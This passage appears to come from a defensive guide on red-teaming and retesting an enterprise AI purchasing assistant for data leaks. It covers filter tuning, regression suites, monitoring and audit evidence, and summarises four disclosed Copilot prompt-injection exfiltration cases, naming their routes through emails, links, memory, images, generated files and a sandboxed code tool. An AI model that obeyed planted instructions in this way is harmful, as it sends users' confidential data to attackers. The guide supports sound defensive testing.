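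The testers should hold back whole techniques, because rewordings of one attack could otherwise end up in both the tuning set and the test set. Suppose they have 60 attacks, five for each of 12 techniques. They give the developers eight techniques and keep four. The tuned filter blocks 38 of the 40 attacks the developers have seen, but only 9 of the 20 they haven't. The second result is the better guide to how the filter will handle a new technique, although 20 attacks are too few for a precise estimate.

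Some of the held-back attacks should also arrive in a format that wasn't used for tuning. PIGuard's training data included many of the attacks in another set, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the whole set inside tool results, the detector caught 52.1% of the attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the others, so training on the same wording didn't help. The purchasing firm could tune its filter on emails and hold back some attacks that arrive in attachments.

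The testers also need to set aside harmless requests that developers don't use for tuning. If developers choose a threshold that blocks exactly 1% of one set of harmless requests, it may block much more of the next set.

Holding back cases leaves developers with fewer examples to learn from, which matters to a small firm with only 60 attacks. The testers will also need new attacks for the next round if the developers change the filter in response to the 11 missed ones, because those will have become part of the tuning.

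## Retesting after release

Test results apply only to the versions and settings that the testers used. The manufacturing firm will change its assistant many times after release, and its suppliers will make their own changes. A safeguard that worked in March may therefore fail in June, even if nobody at the firm has changed it.

### What should trigger a retest

Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, suggests keeping a permanent test in which a public document contains a harmless instruction and a private one contains a marker record. The firm reruns it after any change to the model, the search index, how documents enter it, the access rules or the code that displays answers. Kota also wants each test's record to name the changes that require a rerun, so developers don't have to work this out during a busy release. The table below applies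 the idea to the purchasing assistant.

| Change | What may have stopped working | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Resistance to planted instructions; output checks that expect certain wording | Every test that involves the model, the ordinary tasks, and a new adaptive campaign |
| New system prompt | Instructions on how to treat fetched text | Tests with planted instructions, and the ordinary tasks |
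| New data source or rebuilt index | Permission lists; the filter's coverage | The table of roles and documents for that source, and a harmless instruction to check that the filter runs on it |
| New tool or output feature | Limits on where data can go | Direct calls from each role, connection tests, and a new adaptive campaign |
| Changed permissions | Removal of old access from the index | The affected rows of the table, with the delay timed |
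| Published incident | A safeguard nobody has tested against that weakness | A harmless test of the same weakness |

Companies often replace models. In an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year while keeping the application around it (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). Of those, 45% said that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the original model.

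The survey covered performance in general, so it doesn't show how often a new model makes leaks more likely. But it suggests that developers often rewrite prompts and tools after replacing a model. The firm should repeat its leak tests when this work is finished, even if it already ran them on the day of the swap. It should also retest if it goes back to the old model and the prompts or filters have changed since the swap.

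Some companies use a router, software that chooses a model for each request, so the model can change from one question to the next without anyone editing the application. A firm with a router has to test every model the router can choose, or limit the router to models that have passed. Fine-tuning, as Marshall points out, doesn't carry over to a replacement model. If the firm has trained its model to ignore planted instructions, the replacement won't have had that training.

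Removing data should also trigger a retest, because copies may remain elsewhere. Kota cites a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company Everalbum of misleading users about keeping their photos after they deactivated their accounts. The resulting order covered both the photos and the models developed from them. If the manufacturing firm deletes a supplier's contracts, its testers should check the index, the caches and anything the firm has trained on those contracts, because an on-screen message confirming the deletion is weak evidence.

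The firm won't know about every change to a service it rents, so it should also run its tests on a schedule, perhaps monthly.

### Replaying past findings

A regression suite is a set of tests that a team repeats after each change to check that old faults haven't returned. For the purchasing assistant, it would include tests for every leak the red team has found and for the ordinary tasks that earlier repairs might have blocked.

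Rare leaks take many replays to detect. In the finding about the supplier's email, the assistant leaked a price in 3% of attempts. Suppose an update disables the repair and the leak returns at the same rate. Testers who replayed the attack 20 times would have a 54% chance of missing the leak (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). They would need 99 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Testing the repair directly takes fewer runs, because the sending code is deterministic and each case needs only one. The testers can give the code a prepared message and a record showing that the message drew on a rival's contract, then check that the code blocks the message. They still need some runs of the whole assistant, because an update might stop the application from recording which contracts it used, leaving the sending code with nothing to check.

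Each run should begin by confirming that a permitted buyer can still retrieve the marker contract, in case somebody has deleted it or moved it out of the index.

Even a well-kept suite is a fixed list of attacks, and a system can block old attacks but fail against new ones, as Gemini 2.5 did. After a major change, the firm should therefore add new adaptive tests as well as running the attacks it holds back from tuning. The testers can concentrate on whatever is new. If the assistant can now create spreadsheets, for example, they should spend most of their time trying to extract marker records through spreadsheets, and add any successful attack to the suite.

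A new tool may also need a kind of test that the suite doesn't contain. Kota describes giving an agent a narrow task, such as summarising a contract in one folder, and planting invented records in neighbouring folders that the user can open but hasn't asked the agent to read. The agent should request approval before reading those records. A table of roles and documents wouldn't reveal a failure to ask, because the user has permission to read everything involved.

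### Four disclosures about Copilot

Outside researchers have repeatedly tested Microsoft's Copilot since its release, and four of their disclosures show how a weakness can return in a new form. In each case, they showed that an attacker could extract data.

| Case | Made public | Data at risk | What the user had to do | Safeguards that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 11 June 2025 | Anything in Copilot's input, such as internal memos, strategy documents and personal identifiers | Nothing specific | Guardrails against planted instructions; handling of formatting in answers |
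| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Emails, files in SharePoint and OneDrive, one-time login codes | Click a link | Handling of instructions in search links; timing of checks while the answer was displayed |
| CoSnitch | August 2026 | Conversations with Copilot, and data in connected email, file and calendar accounts | Click a link | Guardrails on requests; protection of Copilot's stored memory |
| ReLeak | 3 December 2026 | Work emails, chats and files | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Filtering of planted instructions; controls on images, generated files and code |

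Aim Security's researchers reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison (2025), and Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time they published in June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* attributes the flaw to design weaknesses typical of assistants that retrieve documents. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

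The SearchLeak vulnerability affected Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enterprise Search. ThaiCERT warns in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) that phishing filters might miss the malicious link because it led to a genuine Microsoft domain. A company that uses Enterprise Search should ask Microsoft what it changed and whether it found that anyone had exploited the vulnerability.

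The security firm Varonis reported the CoSnitch flaw in Copilot in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in mid-August 2026. Varonis found no evidence of abuse. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a version of Copilot connected to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, so the flaw may not have affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product in the other three cases. Instructions planted in Copilot's memory survived a password change, so testers of any assistant with a memory should check that a repair removes planted instructions as well as blocking new ones.

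In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) disclosed three further flaws for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security in 2025. Each attack began with a malicious email that the user didn't need to open. Faisal (2026) writes in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the one in Copilot's code tool on 17 September, the one involving generated files on 11 November and the one involving images on 15 November. Customers didn't need to install anything. Cato knows of no exploitation, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) also reports.

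All the ReLeak attacks got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, and each then sent data out by a different route. Copilot's code tool was supposed to have no network access, but the researchers found a way around the restriction. A firm that relies on a similar restriction should test it, even when the supplier's documentation describes it as complete. Faisal reports Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in saying this, but the flaws it found support the point.

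A suite that replayed only the original EchoLeak email would probably have missed the routes through generated files and code. The firm would do better to test for the result it wants to prevent, which is a marker record reaching an outside server. It can apply that test to every feature that creates, displays or sends something. Kota also advises against replaying a public exploit with real data, and prefers a harmless marker test that the firm can repeat.

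Customers also had to wait for repairs they couldn't make themselves. Fixes took about five months for EchoLeak and eight for CoSnitch. ReLeak's code tool flaw took four to seven weeks to fix, and its other two flaws took 12 to 16 weeks. Until the assistant's developer fixes such a flaw, a customer can only reduce what the assistant reads or does. Microsoft's preview setting that keeps outside emails away from Copilot should have blocked ReLeak emails sent by outsiders, but it would also have hidden every supplier's email from the buyers' Copilot.

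These disclosures can't show how often Copilot leaks data, because researchers publish their successes and rarely count their failed attempts. Three of the four cases came in the last six months of the period, which could mean that Copilot had more weaknesses, more features or more people examining it. The disclosures also leave out faults that customers noticed themselves, such as the CW1226324 error with labelled emails.

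Copilot's disclosures also don't show that it is less safe than products with fewer of them. Widely used assistants from large companies attract researchers, and a small supplier's assistant may have the same flaws with nobody looking for them. Willison wrote in 2025 that researchers had already found the weakness behind EchoLeak in about a dozen other products. One was Slack AI, which Kota says Slack patched after a report from PromptArmor.

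The lack of known exploitation is only partly reassuring, because SiliconANGLE reports that EchoLeak could send data out with no visible sign to users or administrators. Companies that kept no record of Copilot's outgoing requests would have had little chance of noticing an attack.

### Products that passed and then failed

According to Kota, VentureBeat's surveys repeatedly find that roughly 42% to 52% of enterprises that test before release had, in the past 12 months, shipped an AI agent or feature that passed internal tests and later failed in production.

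The individual surveys vary more than this range implies. In VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), half of the 157 enterprises surveyed had released something that passed testing and then failed a customer, and a quarter had done so more than once. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) gives a figure of 61% for August among respondents whose organisations test before release. In October, 42% of those who test said failures had slipped through, but only about half of those failures reached customers.

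On that reading, the share with a customer-facing failure fell from 61% to roughly 21% in two months. Companies are unlikely to have improved so quickly, and differences in the questions or respondents are a more likely explanation. The August survey had 140 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Plumb notes that the July and August surveys used separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, so their results may not apply to companies in general.

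The surveys also don't measure data leakage specifically, since a shopping agent that quotes the wrong price would count as a failure. The manufacturing firm can take the results as a reason to keep testing after release, but it can't use 42% or 52% as the chance that its own assistant will leak data.

### Monitoring between tests

A retest checks the system at one point in time, and an attack may come later. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (February 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that companies should expect security failures as part of normal operation and monitor for them continuously. They reason that all complex software has defects, and that language models are too unpredictable for the formal guarantees that are possible for some ordinary programs. They compare their proposal to the work of teams that already monitor companies' computers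 for intrusions and respond to them.

Zhang and colleagues list what to record for 14 kinds of threat, including leaks of sensitive data and gradual changes in a system's settings or search index. To detect planted instructions, for example, the application would log which documents each search returned, where they came from, and a digital fingerprint of each passage. Investigators could then spot a document that keeps appearing just before something goes wrong, or one that has changed unexpectedly. Monitoring can pick up such an attack even if the red team never thought to test for it.

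VentureBeat found that only about a quarter of enterprises monitor live traffic with real-time quality checks, and some of those checks probably test for poor answers rather than leaks.

Monitoring usually detects a leak only after it has begun, which is the main objection to relying on it. If the purchasing assistant emails one supplier's price to another, an alert ten minutes later can't recall the message, but it can stop the next fifty and show the firm which supplier to contact. To prevent the first leak, the monitor would have to hold each message until it had checked it, which would make it a filter, with a filter's false alarms. Zhang and colleagues regard commands in a tool's results as a strong sign of an attack, because they expect tools to return structured data. That may work for an order system, but not for a search of business email, which is full of genuine requests.

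Monitoring creates another store of confidential data. The proposed records include the full text of prompts and retrieved passages, so the log of an HR officer's session could contain salaries. Storing only identifiers and fingerprints reduces this risk, but investigators may not be able to tell exactly what an answer revealed. The firm could keep full text for a few days and identifiers for much longer. It could also include the log in the next red-team exercise.

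The Copilot cases suggest how long customers should keep logs. When Cato published ReLeak on 3 December, a customer with a 90-day log could look back only to 4 September, two weeks after Cato's last report to Microsoft. Checking back to the first report, on 29 July, would have required at least 127 days of logs. For CoSnitch, it would have required about eight months. Even then, a customer may not have access to records of requests that the supplier's servers made.

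Red teaming can also test the monitoring. If testers send 20 marker records to an outside account and the security team receives alerts for 12, the eight missed records show where the monitoring needs attention. Any suspicious event in live use can become a new regression test.

### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor, such as an auditor or a customer's security team, has to decide whether the firm's tests still apply to the assistant people use today. This requires the test records, with marker records in place of real data wherever possible. A policy or a completed checklist isn't enough. Kota argues that a system can be approved on a completed checklist and still break the promise the checklist was meant to protect.

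| Evidence | What to check |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which data, recipients, actors and routes the firm chose before testing, and who approved the choice |
| Dates | When each test ran, and what has changed since |
| Versions | Whether the model, prompt, index, filters, tools and access rules in the test match the live system |
| Failures | Every finding, including those the firm accepted, with the number of attempts and the logs that confirm each leak |
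| Fixes | What the firm changed, when, and who was responsible |
| Retests | Results for the original attack, ordinary tasks and new attacks after the fix |
| Gaps | What nobody tested, how valuable the data behind it is, and who accepted the risk |

A good first step is to compare the test dates with the dates of version changes. If the last adaptive test ran on 3 March and the firm changed its model on 10 May, the March results are weak evidence of how well the current model resists planted instructions. They may still be good evidence about the sending code if neither the code nor the information it receives has changed.

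The assessor can then choose two or three findings the firm has marked as fixed and ask the team to rerun them on the current configuration. This quickly shows whether the regression suite works and whether anyone maintains it. If a report lists no failures, the assessor should ask for proof that the markers were retrievable and that the planted instructions reached the model.

Suppliers will hold some of the evidence. Microsoft didn't explain how it fixed CoSnitch, for example, so a customer can't tell which safeguard changed or design a test for that change. The firm can still ask its suppliers for the dates of fixes and model changes, and for the results of their own retests. The list of gaps should include anything a supplier won't provide, along with any marker tests the firm has run on the same route.
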